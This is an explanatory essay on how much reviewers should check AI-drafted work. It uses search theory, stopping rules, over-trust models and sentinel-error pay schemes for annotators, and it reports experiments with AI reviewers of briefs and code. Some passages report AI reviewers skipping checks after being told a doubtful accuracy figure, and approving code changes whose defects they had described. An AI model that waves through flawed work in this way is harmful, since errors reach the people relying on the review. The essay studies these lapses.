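With a 10% limit on false alarms, the first step brings the largest gain, as in the simple model. With a 0.1% limit, the first step adds less than 5 percentage points and the fourth adds nearly 14. Under the stricter limit, a reviewer needs a lot of evidence before flagging an output, and a quick look seldom provides enough. Each further look brings more of the wrong outputs close to that threshold, where a little more evidence is enough to flag them.

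The slope of the curve shows exactly where this happens. An extra unit of evidence raises detection by φ(a − b√I) × b/(2√I), where φ is the height of the bell curve. The second factor always shrinks as evidence accumulates. The first grows until detection reaches one half. The growth wins, and returns increase, wherever

b√I(a − b√I) > 1.

The left side has a maximum of a²/4, reached when b√I equals a/2. It can therefore exceed 1 only if a is above 2, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate below 2.28%. Gan and Gan calculate that returns increase until detection reaches 28.5% when the false-alarm rate is 1%, and 35.7% when it is 0.1%.

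Reviewers in the studies above mostly worked outside this region. The teaching experts' false-alarm rate of 10% is well above the 2.28% limit. Follow-up tests confirmed about 90% of the CT radiologists' positive reports, which implies that they wrongly flagged roughly 2% of clear scans. That is so close to the limit that any increasing returns would be too slight to notice.

Better AI could push reviewers into the region where returns can increase. Once false alarms outnumber catches, an organisation has a reason to tell reviewers to flag only what they are sure of. In the earlier example with 198 false alarms and 50 catches, the reviewer would have to cut her false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.5% to make the two numbers equal, which is well inside that region.

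Her optimal effort then no longer falls smoothly as the AI improves. In the last column of the table, the average return per unit of evidence is highest at about 12 units. If every unit takes her the same effort, her best choice is therefore always to gather at least that much evidence or almost none. As the AI error rate falls, she keeps checking thoroughly until doing so is no longer worth the effort, and then she stops almost completely. At that point her catch rate drops from about 65% to nearly zero, and escaped errors almost triple even though the AI has become slightly more accurate.

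## An analyst checking AI-drafted financial briefs

Lijo imagines two financial analysts who each need a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. Writing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes, so both have an AI draft it. The first analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. She saves 28 minutes more than the first analyst, but her brief still contains two wrong figures, and whoever finds them will have to spend time correcting them.

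Lijo counts that later time too, so checking, repairs and escaped errors are all measured in minutes. Finding an error takes 1/k minutes of checking on average. Repairing it takes R minutes, and an error that escapes takes up D minutes of somebody's time later. Lijo's running example sets 1/k = 5, R = 10 and D = 600, so an escaped error takes up ten hours. These numbers are illustrative, but with them the model gives exact checking times.

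Effort, e, is now the number of minutes the analyst spends checking. The effort cost is also measured in minutes, so it is linear, c(e) = e, whereas the first section assumed it was convex. Detection follows the exponential curve. Lijo also assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that the analyst decides in advance how long to check.

### Why steady looking gives an exponential curve

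The exponential curve comes from the Second World War, when the US Navy was planning how its planes and ships should search for enemy submarines. The mathematician Bernard Koopman set out the theory in a 1946 navy report. Philip Morse, who had headed the navy's operations research group, later wrote an introduction for people planning real searches.

A lookout's eyes don't sweep smoothly over the sea. As Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, explains, they rest on one spot for a quarter to half a second and then jump to another. Let g be the chance that a single glimpse reveals the target. If the lookout aims each glimpse at random, the chance of still not having found the target after n glimpses is (1 − g)ⁿ. When g is small, this is very close to exp(−n·g). The number of glimpses grows in proportion to time, so n·g equals k·e for some constant k, and the chance of having found the target is

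q(e) = 1 − exp(−k·e).

With a mean search time of five minutes, an analyst catches 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen.

Morse gives the example of a person looking for one book in a large, randomly ordered bookcase. Experiments roughly confirm the formula, with people searching 100 to 200 books a minute. At 150 books a minute, a bookcase of 750 books has a mean search time of five minutes, the same as Lijo's brief. The searcher sometimes pulls out a book that only looks like the right one. Morse reports that these false alarms slow the search but do not seem to change the shape of the curve.

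Searching at random wastes effort, because the searcher covers some places twice and others not at all. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) compares it with a perfectly orderly search by someone who always recognises the target when it comes within range. With enough effort to cover the area exactly once, the orderly searcher finds the target every time and the random searcher finds it 63% of the time. To reach a 79% chance, the random searcher needs almost twice as much effort. Koopman thought real searches fall between these extremes. An analyst who ticks off the figures in a brief one by one is close to the orderly extreme, where the chance of detection rises in proportion to effort until it reaches 100%.

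The detection speed can also change during a search. *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling* (Forrest, 1975) gives a more general formula that replaces k·e with the detection speed added up over the whole search. If an analyst starts with the figures that look most suspicious, her detection speed is high at first and lower later, so her returns diminish faster than the exponential curve implies. De Guenin considered the exponential assumption "fairly realistic in many military applications" but saw definite drawbacks in others (*Optimum Distribution of Effort*, 1961).

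### The logarithmic checking rule

Catching an error saves the downstream cost but requires a repair, so B, the gain from catching one, is D − R minutes, or 590 in the example. With the exponential curve and a linear cost, the stopping rule p·B·q′(e) = c′(e) becomes

p·(D − R)·k·exp(−k·e) = 1.

Setting e to zero gives the checking threshold, which Lijo writes with a dagger:

p† = (1/k) / (D − R) = 5/590, or about 0.85%.

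Above the threshold, the stopping rule simplifies to exp(−k·e) = p†/p, and the best checking time is

e = (1/k)·ln(p/p†).

The escaped-error rate, p·exp(−k·e), is then p·(p†/p) = p†, so the AI error rate p cancels out. As long as the analyst checks at all, 0.85% of her briefs go out with an error, whether the AI gets a third of its drafts wrong or one in fifty.

| AI error rate (p) | Minutes of checking | Share of errors caught | Briefs with an escaped error | Expected minutes in total |
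|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97.2% | 0.85% | 25.8 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 91.5% | 0.85% | 18.3 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83.1% | 0.85% | 14.4 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 57.6% | 0.85% | 9.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15.3% | 0.85% | 5.9 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.50% | 3.0 |

The last column is the sum of checking, repairs and downstream costs. It falls in every row, so a better AI always helps, but until the analyst stops checking, the benefit is saved time, not better briefs.

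The analyst keeps checking until the chance that the draft contains an error she has missed falls to 0.85%, when another minute of checking is no longer worthwhile. With a worse AI, she starts with a higher chance of an error and takes longer to reach 0.85%, but she still stops there. Lijo traces this result to Koopman's *The Theory of Search* (1957), which deals with dividing search effort among several places. The analyst's problem is the case with only one place.

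Each tenfold cut in the AI's error rate saves the same amount of checking time, (1/k)·ln 10, or 11.5 minutes in the example. If the stakes are high enough to put the checking threshold below 0.1%, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% saves the same amount of time as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, although the first is a much larger gain on a leaderboard.

The analyst needs a lower threshold to let fewer errors through, and faster checking is one way to lower it. Suppose the AI errs 10% of the time and starts linking each figure to its source, which halves the mean time to find an error. The threshold falls to 0.42%, half as many errors escape, and checking time drops from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. Halving the AI's error rate instead of adding links would save slightly less checking time and leave escapes unchanged. If the AI is already very accurate, faster checking can make it worthwhile to check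 for longer. At an error rate of 1%, the links would raise the analyst's best checking time from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because each minute of checking would be more likely to find an error.

If the analyst counts only 60 of the 600 downstream minutes, because other people spend the rest, her own threshold rises to 5/50, or 10%.

Checking limits how much time AI can save. Lijo illustrates this with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, where an expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review an output. Even an AI that produced perfect work instantly could speed up the job only 3.7 times if the expert spent that long reviewing every output.

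The escape rate stays constant as the AI improves only if the detection curve is exponential and the cost is linear. With a convex cost, the rate can fall steadily, or rise and then fall, depending on the detection curve. Lijo also tried curves on which the detection speed rises or falls during the search, and found that the escape rate drifted. Even on the exponential curve, the rate changes slightly if the analyst stops as soon as she finds an error. Escapes are then 0.60% when the AI errs 30% of the time and 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time. When errors are common, her search often ends early, so it makes sense for her to plan a longer one.

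### How many clean drafts justify dropping the check

According to the checking rule, the analyst should stop reviewing once the AI's error rate is below 0.85%. To learn whether it is, she has to audit drafts thoroughly and count the errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n audited drafts are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold, she needs enough clean drafts that an AI at the threshold would produce such a run at most 5% of the time:

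(1 − 0.0085)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

With the unrounded threshold, this gives n = 352. A convenient approximation is 3/p†, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

All 352 drafts must be correct, so the test is hard to pass even for an AI whose error rate is below the threshold. An AI that errs 0.4% of the time, less than half the threshold, has only about a 24% chance of passing. At 15 minutes each, the audits take 88 hours, and on the exponential curve a 15-minute audit still misses 5% of errors. The result applies only to the kind of task the analyst audited, and a new version of the AI would need its own audits.

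Higher stakes require more evidence. If an escaped error results in 6,000 lost minutes instead of 600, the threshold falls to 0.08% and the analyst needs about 3,600 clean drafts. An organisation that produces a few hundred briefs a year would need a decade or more to collect that many, so it might never have enough evidence to justify dropping review.

### The cost of over-trust

Suppose the analyst believes that the AI errs m times less often than it does. She applies the checking rule to p/m instead of p, so she checks for (1/k)·ln m fewer minutes. Escapes rise from p† to m·p†. Each additional escape costs D − R minutes more than catching the error would have, so together they cost

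(m − 1)·p†·(D − R) = (m − 1)/k.

Subtracting the checking time she saves gives her net loss per draft:

(1/k)·(m − 1 − ln m).

With m = 10, the analyst saves 11.5 minutes of checking and lets an error through in 8.5% of briefs instead of 0.85%. The additional errors lead to an average loss of 45 minutes per brief, so the net loss is 33.5 minutes. A record of her working hours would show only the time she saves, about 12 minutes including the repairs she no longer makes.

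The formula also covers under-trust, which corresponds to values of m below 1.

| Belief is wrong by a factor of | Minutes lost per draft through over-trust | Minutes lost per draft through under-trust |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 33.5 | 7.0 |

If an analyst overestimates the AI's error rate by a factor of m, she wastes time checking, but her checking time grows only with the logarithm of m. If she underestimates the rate by the same factor, errors escape m times as often, so the losses grow almost in proportion to m. Lijo advises erring "in the paranoid direction". Misjudging the rate by a factor of two does very little harm either way, so the analyst needs only a rough estimate.

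The figures in the over-trust column apply only if the analyst still does some checking, which at m = 10 requires a true error rate above 8.5%. At lower rates she doesn't check at all, and her loss is smaller because the AI makes fewer errors for her to miss. If the true rate is 5%, for example, she loses 15.6 minutes per draft.

In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster but made more mistakes. The researchers chose a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Lijo calculates that using the AI saved time overall only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. Too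 much trust in the AI would explain the result, but so would low stakes, since little may have depended on the answers. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the stakes or tell participants how often the AI was wrong.

### Over-trust that grows as AI improves

Lijo's m stays the same however good the AI becomes, but Qi and Wang model a worker whose misjudgement grows as the AI improves. She knows the AI's scale, perhaps from its version or price, but overestimates how much scale improves its work. If she thinks scale is twice as effective as it is, she believes the error rate is p² when it is really p. When the AI is wrong half the time, she believes it is wrong a quarter of the time, so m is 2. When it is wrong 10% of the time, she believes the rate is 1%, so m is 10.

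If we put this belief into Lijo's checking rule, the escape rate is no longer constant. As long as the analyst does any checking, the rate equals p†/p, so it rises as the AI's error rate falls. Errors escape in 2.8% of briefs when the AI errs 30% of the time and in 8.5% when it errs 10% of the time. Once the true error rate is below about 9%, she stops checking, and further improvements in the AI reduce escapes again.

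Qi and Wang count successful projects instead of escaped errors, and every project takes time to set up. Suppose setting up a project takes as long as finding an error does on average. Their formulas then imply that a worker whose AI contributes nothing completes about 32 successful projects in the time it takes to set up 100. A worker who knows that their AI fails on 71% of projects completes 38. A worker who believes that the same AI fails on only half of its projects skips review and completes 29, fewer than with an AI that contributes nothing.

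Under-trust is less harmful here too. The worker spends too long on each project, but her output still grows as the AI improves. Mild under-trust can even raise the firm's profit. The firm pays for the AI on every project, and a worker who ignores this cost reviews less and takes on more projects than the firm would like. Under-trust brings her review time closer to what the firm prefers. Qi and Wang doubt that experience will correct workers' beliefs, because an AI's performance varies between tasks and new models arrive before people have learned how good the old ones were.

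### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in an experiment of 540 separate sessions. The experiment included no human reviewers, so it provides no direct evidence of how people check. Its advantage is that the experimenter can set the error rate, tell the reviewer that rate and count every check.

Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the quarter ending in June 2026, nine figures in all. The companies filed these results after the models' training data was collected, so the reviewer could not know them from memory. A draft was either correct or contained one planted error, such as transposed digits or a figure from another company. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's statement at a time, and nine lookups covered every relevant line. Its instructions were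 to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each escaped error as 600. A complete check therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was better than no check if more than 4.5% (27/600) of drafts contained an error.

Lijo first measured the detection curve on drafts that each contained an error, giving the reviewer 0, 1, 3 or 9 lookups per draft, with 25 drafts at each level. The reviewer caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the errors, respectively. The first lookup helped most because the reviewer chose it well, finding the error about twice as often as a random lookup would have. This supports the prediction of diminishing returns, and an exponential curve fits the results better than a straight line, though not closely. The fitted curve predicts catch rates of about 28%, 62% and 95% for 1, 3 and 9 lookups. After the first lookup, each one added an average of 8 or 9 percentage points until the check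 was complete, much as in an orderly search.

In 120 further reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and let it decide how much to check. As predicted, it checked more on average when the error rate was higher. But in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, whereas the logarithmic rule predicts that lookups increase gradually with the error rate. At an error rate of 2%, three-quarters of the reviews included no lookups. At 5%, 54% included all nine, and at 10% and above, every review did. The reviewer was comparing the cost of checking every line with the cost of checking none, and at 2% it often wrote out the calculation.

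Checking either every line or none wasted little time on this task. With the measured catch rates, the policy that takes the least time overall is to look up nothing below an error rate of about 1.6%, one line between 1.6% and 5.9%, and all nine above that. At 2%, looking up one line would have saved less than a minute per draft compared with looking up none. At 5%, it would have saved about four minutes compared with looking up all nine. Checking did not increase gradually with the error rate, partly because the reviewer ignored partial checks and partly because, given its actual detection curve, they would have helped little.

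Lijo then tested over-trust on 40 drafts, of which 30% contained an error. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it made at least one lookup in every review and let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. The false figure saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but led the reviewer to miss errors worth 135 minutes.

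Most of this harm came from the false belief and very little from how the reviewer acted on it. One lookup is the cheapest policy when the true error rate is 3%, and at the measured catch rate, that policy would have let errors through in about 20% of these briefs. Across all versions of this test, the reviewer corrected the error in all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed it, so it had not become more willing to accept errors it saw. All 16 missed errors were in reviews where it never looked up such a line.

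Warning the reviewer hardly helped. In a third version, Lijo again gave the 3% figure but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. Errors escaped in 17.5% of briefs. In a study of AI code review that Lijo cites, removing misleading background information restored detection, but warning against it did not. If people respond the same way, organisations would do better to withhold doubtful accuracy figures from reviewers than to add a caveat.

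The experiment could not test the constant escape rate. At error rates of 10% and above, the reviewer checked every line and no errors escaped, because nine lookups are a complete search, whereas the exponential curve never quite reaches 100%. At 5% only one draft contained an error, and at 2% none did. Lijo had also planned to measure how well the reviewer caught the drafting AI's own errors, but Claude Haiku 5.5 made none in 140 briefs. The audit formula therefore puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, which is under the 4.5% at which a complete check becomes worthwhile. Yet when the reviewer had no information about the drafter, it checked every line of all 20 drafts it received and found nothing to correct. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing this way cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and neither method let an error through.

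### AI code reviewers at three effort levels

Developers can set how much effort an AI model puts into an answer, so researchers can measure a detection curve on harder material. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes at low, medium and high effort. All the changes came from AI coding agents and had passed a benchmark's original tests. By stricter tests and a later recheck of the labels, 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The reviewers could read the surrounding code and run their own tests.

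| Reviewer | Wrong changes caught, of 55 (low, medium, high) | Correct changes rejected, of 35 (low, medium, high) | Average cost per review in US cents (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 18, 29, 30 | 2, 2, 2 | 4.4, 9.5, 12.0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 19, 22, 28 | 2, 3, 3 | 2.3, 2.7, 4.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 12, 20, 27 | 2, 7, 4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 |

Opus, the largest of the three models, made nearly all its gain between low and medium effort. It caught 11 more wrong changes at medium than at low, and only one more at high. Sonnet gained more between medium and high. Haiku's catches rose by similar amounts at each step, but at medium effort it also rejected five more correct changes than at low, so its overall accuracy improved only at high effort.

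All three models show diminishing returns per dollar. Shen and colleagues calculate that each additional catch cost more when moving from medium to high effort than from low to medium. The cost rose from 41 cents to $2.30 for Opus, from 12 cents to 30 for Sonnet, and from under 2 cents to about 5 for Haiku. Sonnet's results look like increasing returns when plotted by effort setting, but the settings are not equally spaced. Moving Sonnet from medium to high cost about five times as much as moving it from low to medium.

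The catch rates are less certain, because the stricter tests may demand more than the original task did. Shen and colleagues used an AI model to classify the 55 wrong changes. It judged that the task clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 cases and did not require it in 32. Some of the apparent misses may therefore have been reasonable decisions. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the reviewer described the defect and approved the change anyway. More effort may have changed such decisions and also revealed more defects.

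If the labels are right, even high effort caught only about half of the errors, whereas nine lookups caught every error in the financial briefs. A ceiling like this changes the prediction about better AI. Suppose that unlimited checking would catch only a share Q of errors, so that q(e) = Q·(1 − exp(−k·e)). The derivation for the analyst then gives an escape rate of

p† + p·(1 − Q)

as long as checking is worthwhile. The first term is the constant from before, and the second consists of errors that the reviewer could never have caught. With a ceiling of 55% and the analyst's other numbers, cutting the AI's error rate from 30% to 10% would lower escapes from 14.3% to 5.3%. A better AI then makes the finished work more accurate even while the reviewer is still checking it.

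## Annotators paid to correct AI labels

Companies that train AI models or analyse large data sets pay people to label data, for example to mark the pedestrians in a video frame. Many labelling platforms now show the annotator a label that an AI has proposed, and she either corrects it or submits it unchanged. She usually has no stake in the finished data set, so B, her gain from catching an error, is whatever the employer pays her for it.

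Yin and colleagues model an employer who pays an annotator to correct AI labels. The employer can find out whether a submitted label is right but cannot see how carefully the annotator checked it. If the AI's label is wrong with probability p, and the annotator catches an error with probability q(e) when she puts in effort e, then her label is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). This falls to 1 − p if she submits the AI's label unread. She knows the payment rule, p and q, and chooses the effort that maximises her expected pay minus her effort cost. Her pay can be zero but never negative.

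As AI improves, careful checking turns up fewer errors, so an employer who pays for accuracy has to pay more to keep anyone checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox" in a 2025 paper of that name. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

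The idea that a better AI can harm a firm by making its staff less diligent predates Bastani and Cachon's work. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by Susan Athey and colleagues in which this happens, and in which a firm may leave decisions to people because having authority motivates them to pay attention. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a model with a similar result and then tested it on recruiters. Bastani and Cachon's contribution concerns what a firm must pay for effort. According to a Knowledge at Wharton summary, written partly by AI, they conclude that a firm may rationally delay adopting a better AI, choose a less reliable one, or use the AI with no human review, even when a person and the AI together would produce the best work.

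### Why the reward grows as the AI improves

Suppose the employer pays a reward R for each correct label. The annotator's expected payoff is

R·(1 − p(1 − q(e))) − c(e).

She stops checking where p·R·q′(e) = c′(e), as any reviewer does whose gain from a catch is R. To get a particular effort from her, the employer therefore has to offer

R = c′(e) / (p·q′(e)).

For a given target effort, the slopes c′(e) and q′(e) are fixed, so the reward is inversely proportional to the AI error rate p. For example, if q(e) = e, c(e) = e²/2, and the employer wants an effort of 0.8, then c′(e) = 0.8, q′(e) = 1, and the reward is 0.8/p cents.

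| AI error rate (p) | Reward per correct label (cents) | Expected pay per label at effort 0.8 | Expected pay per label at zero effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 7.84 | 7.20 |
| 1% | 80 | 79.84 | 79.20 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 799.84 | 799.20 |

Checking earns the annotator an extra 0.64 cents per label in every row, and the effort costs her 0.32 cents. Nearly all the rest of her pay is for labels that the AI got right without her. The employer cannot withhold that money, because a correct label looks the same whether or not she checked it.

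The table also shows why an employer might give up on review. When the AI errs 1% of the time and a wrong label costs the employer 10 dollars, an effort of 0.8 prevents 8 cents of losses per label on average. That is 25 times what the effort costs the annotator, but getting her to make that effort would cost the employer 80 cents.

Such an employer can prefer a worse AI. Suppose the employer chooses the reward that minimises the sum of pay and losses. If the AI errs 10% of the time, the best reward is 10 cents per correct label. The annotator then checks at full effort and no errors get through, so the total cost is 10 cents per label. If the AI errs 5% of the time, full effort costs 20 cents per label. Below an error rate of about 3%, review costs more than it saves, and the employer does better to accept the losses, which average 30 cents per label at 3%. The total cost drops below that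 of the 10% AI only when the error rate is below 1%. This example exaggerates the appeal of a bad AI because it assumes that an annotator works no harder when she has more labels to repair.

Knowledge at Wharton advises firms to look for an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. The formula shows how much this could save. Suppose an AI mislabels 1% of tasks overall, but all its errors fall within a recognisable tenth of the tasks, where its error rate is 10%. The employer can offer 8 cents per correct label on those tasks and use the AI alone on the rest. Pay then averages about 0.8 cents per label across the data set, a hundredth of what the employer would have to pay if the same number of errors could be anywhere.

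### Other ways of paying for accuracy

An employer could reward accuracy in more complicated ways, for example with a bonus for getting at least 99% of labels right. Yin and colleagues prove that no such scheme solves the problem. In their general theorem, pay can depend in any way on which of the annotator's labels are right, and also on chance, as long as another correct label never reduces it. To sustain a given effort, the expected pay must be at least

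μ⁻¹(C·log(1/p)),

where μ(w) is the value that the annotator puts on a payment w, μ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function, and C is a constant that depends on the target effort. If she values every cent equally, the minimum is simply C·log(1/p). It rises without limit as the AI error rate approaches zero.

The proof looks at how steeply pay must rise with accuracy. Let x be the share of her labels that are right and u(x) the expected value to her of the pay that this accuracy brings. A little more effort raises x by p·q′(e), so she will maintain the target effort only if p·q′(e)·u′(x) is at least c′(e). At that effort, the share of wrong labels, 1 − x, equals p(1 − q(e)). Using this to replace p gives

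u′(x) ≥ C / (1 − x), where C = (1 − q(e))·c′(e) / q′(e).

Pay must therefore rise more and more steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. Adding up these slopes from a point where pay is at least zero gives the logarithm. In the running example C is 0.16, so each tenfold cut in the AI error rate raises the minimum by 0.37 cents. The flat reward grows much faster, rising tenfold with each cut, but the minimum is only a lower bound, and the theorem doesn't identify a scheme that achieves it.

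The proof assumes that a single payment rule must work at every AI error rate. An employer who knows the current rate and changes the rule as the AI improves has more options. Suppose the employer pays the annotator only if all the labels in a batch of n are right. The pay per label needed for a given effort is then 1/n of what it is under the flat reward. If each batch is large enough to contain one AI error on average, an effort of 0.8 costs about 0.8 cents per label however good the AI is.

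This scheme has serious practical drawbacks. At an error rate of 0.1%, each batch contains 1,000 labels, and the employer must know the right answer to all of them before deciding whether to pay. An employer who already had those answers would not need the annotator. The annotator would also have an 18% chance of earning nothing for the batch despite making the effort the employer wanted.

Spot checks reduce the employer's work but not the expected pay. If the employer verifies one label in ten and pays only for those, each one that is correct has to earn ten times as much. Labelling companies often use "gold questions" for these checks, tasks whose answers they already know. If an AI has a 1% error rate on both gold questions and other tasks, an annotator who copies it gets 99 gold questions in 100 right.

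With agreement checks, an employer pays an annotator when her label matches someone else's, so the employer doesn't need known answers. Bohren and Kravitz design such payments for crowd workers whose employer has no direct signal of quality. The employer hires several people for the same task and compares their answers to monitor them. But when annotators review AI labels, two of them can agree without looking at the task if both accept the AI's label.

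Suppose an annotator is paid when her label matches that of a second annotator, who sees the same AI label and catches errors with probability 0.8. When the AI is wrong, the first annotator is paid 80% of the time if she catches the error and 20% of the time if she misses it, so catching it raises her chance of payment by only 60 percentage points. To give her the same incentive, the employer has to offer two-thirds more per match than it would per correct label, or 133 cents per match at an AI error rate of 1%. If the second annotator copies every AI label, the first loses her payment whenever she corrects an error.

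### Penalties for escaped errors

All these results assume that pay cannot be negative. Yin and colleagues keep this assumption throughout, but the following derivation drops it. Suppose the employer pays a fixed wage per label and deducts a penalty P for each escaped error. The annotator expects to lose p(1 − q(e))·P per label, so she makes the target effort if

P = c′(e) / (p·q′(e)).

This is the same amount as the reward in the table: 8 cents, 80 cents or 8 dollars. But her expected loss from penalties is

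p(1 − q(e))·P = (1 − q(e))·c′(e) / q′(e),

which no longer contains p. In the example it is 0.16 cents per label whatever the AI error rate. A wage of 0.48 cents covers this loss and the 0.32 cents of effort, and after penalties the employer pays 0.32 cents per label on average. The penalty gives the annotator the same reason to check as the reward did, but the employer no longer pays a large sum for each label that the AI got right.

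The expected penalty is small because large penalties are rare, but most objections to them concern the size of each one. Suppose each annotator earns $4.80 for checking 1,000 labels from an AI that errs 0.1% of the time. About 18% of the annotators will miss at least one error, even if they all make the effort the employer asked for. The penalty is $8, so these annotators will finish the job owing the employer money. They may be unable or unwilling to pay, and others may refuse the work once they understand the terms.

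If the employer wrongly marks one correct label in 1,000 as an error, an annotator who faces an 8-dollar penalty expects to lose another 0.8 cents per label, which is more than her wage for that label. If the employer verifies only 1% of labels, the penalty for each error it finds has to be 800 dollars.

An employer who cannot penalize workers has to motivate them with rewards for doing well. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, study a related model in which a worker chooses between high effort, which always succeeds, and low effort, which sometimes fails. To get high effort, the firm must pay a wage for success that is at least the worker's extra cost of high effort divided by the chance that low effort fails. If high effort costs the worker 1 cent more and low effort fails 10% of the time, the wage must be at least 10 cents.

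Fahn and colleagues assume that AI reduces the cost of acceptable work more than the cost of careful work. If the gap between these costs widens from 1 cent to 1.5, the lowest wage for careful work rises from 10 cents to 15. Firms may then replace well-paid, careful jobs with low-paid, low-effort ones, even when the careful jobs would create more total value. In some cases the firm's profits fall too.

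### Paying for planted errors

AI errors become too rare to motivate the annotator, so Yin and colleagues propose adding more of them. For each task, there is a probability ρ that the employer turns it into a sentinel task by showing the annotator a label that the employer knows to be wrong. If she corrects it, she receives a bonus b. The bonus doesn't depend on her accuracy on ordinary tasks, and she chooses her effort without knowing which tasks are sentinels. Her best effort satisfies

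ρ·b·q′(e) = c′(e).

The AI error rate does not appear in this condition. In the running example, a sentinel rate of 5% and a bonus of 16 cents give ρ·b = 0.8, so the annotator chooses an effort of 0.8. Her expected bonus is 0.05 × 16 × 0.8 = 0.64 cents per task, whether the AI errs 10% of the time or 0.1%. Checking earned her the same extra amount under the flat reward.

Restricting the bonus to sentinel tasks matters as much as planting the errors. If the employer planted errors in 5% of tasks but paid 16 cents for every correct label, the annotator could earn most of that money by copying the AI. She can also usually earn the reward for a gold question by copying the AI if the AI behaves normally on it.

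Because her effort stays at 0.8, she catches 80% of the AI's natural errors however rare they become. She misses the other 20%, or 0.2·p, so missed errors fall in proportion to the AI's errors, and better AI leads to better labels.

The sentinel rate and the bonus affect the annotator's effort only through their product. The employer could plant errors in 1% of tasks and pay 80 cents for each correction, or plant them in 20% and pay 4 cents. The expected bonus is the same, but frequent sentinels make her spend more time on tasks whose answers the employer already has, and rare ones make her pay depend more on luck. The employer must also pay to create each sentinel and verify its answer.

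Yin and colleagues work out the best design for an employer who uses the labels to estimate a statistic and also pays a fixed amount per label. With the detection curve and effort cost used here and a given sentinel rate, the best bonus makes annotators' expected bonus earnings equal their fixed pay. At a 5% sentinel rate, the 16-cent bonus is therefore best if the fixed pay is 0.64 cents per label.

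Sentinels also measure how well annotators check labels. If annotators cannot tell sentinels apart from ordinary tasks, the share of planted errors they correct estimates q(e). About 250 sentinels are enough to estimate a catch rate near 80% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. At a sentinel rate of 5%, the employer has that many after 5,000 tasks. The employer would need to verify about 250,000 labels to find 250 natural errors from an AI with an error rate of 0.1%.

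### Whether people recognise planted errors

An annotator who could recognise every sentinel at a glance would correct those labels, collect the bonuses and submit the rest unchecked. How easily she can recognise them depends on how the employer makes them, and Yin and colleagues suggest two methods. The employer can alter correct AI labels, for instance by moving the box around a pedestrian. This is easy to do in large numbers, but the altered labels may not resemble the AI's own mistakes. The employer can also reuse old AI errors that people have already corrected. Because these are real AI mistakes, she should not be able to tell them from new ones, but a good AI makes few of them.

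A planted error also has to be the right size. A careful annotator may reasonably accept a box that the employer has moved by a few pixels, but she will notice without checking if it has moved halfway across the picture. Yin and colleagues point out that planted errors can be easier to repair than natural ones and still work, as long as they take the same effort to find. In proofreading, for example, most of the work is reading closely enough to notice a mistake.

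Partial recognition weakens the scheme gradually. The annotator's effort on an ordinary-looking task depends on how likely she thinks it is to be a sentinel. Suppose she instantly recognises half of the sentinels in the running example. Only 2.6% of the remaining tasks are sentinels, so her effort on them falls to 0.41. She corrects all the sentinels she recognises and 41% of the others, so she scores about 71% on planted errors but catches only 41% of the AI's natural errors. An employer who trusted the score would greatly overestimate the quality of the data.

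Airports have long planted errors for their screeners to find. Many use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and other threats into the images of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. The insertions may also counter people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A screener who spots a projected threat learns immediately that it was fictitious. The incentive is a penalty rather than a bonus, since under EU rules screeners at many airports who find too few projected threats must retrain and pass a test before they can return to work.

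The projected images are often unconvincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images from a European airport. The ratings indicated that 34% of the images contained a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario. Some objects appeared to pass through other items or float at odd angles. In one kind of unrealistic scenario, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of images that showed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed it in a bag.

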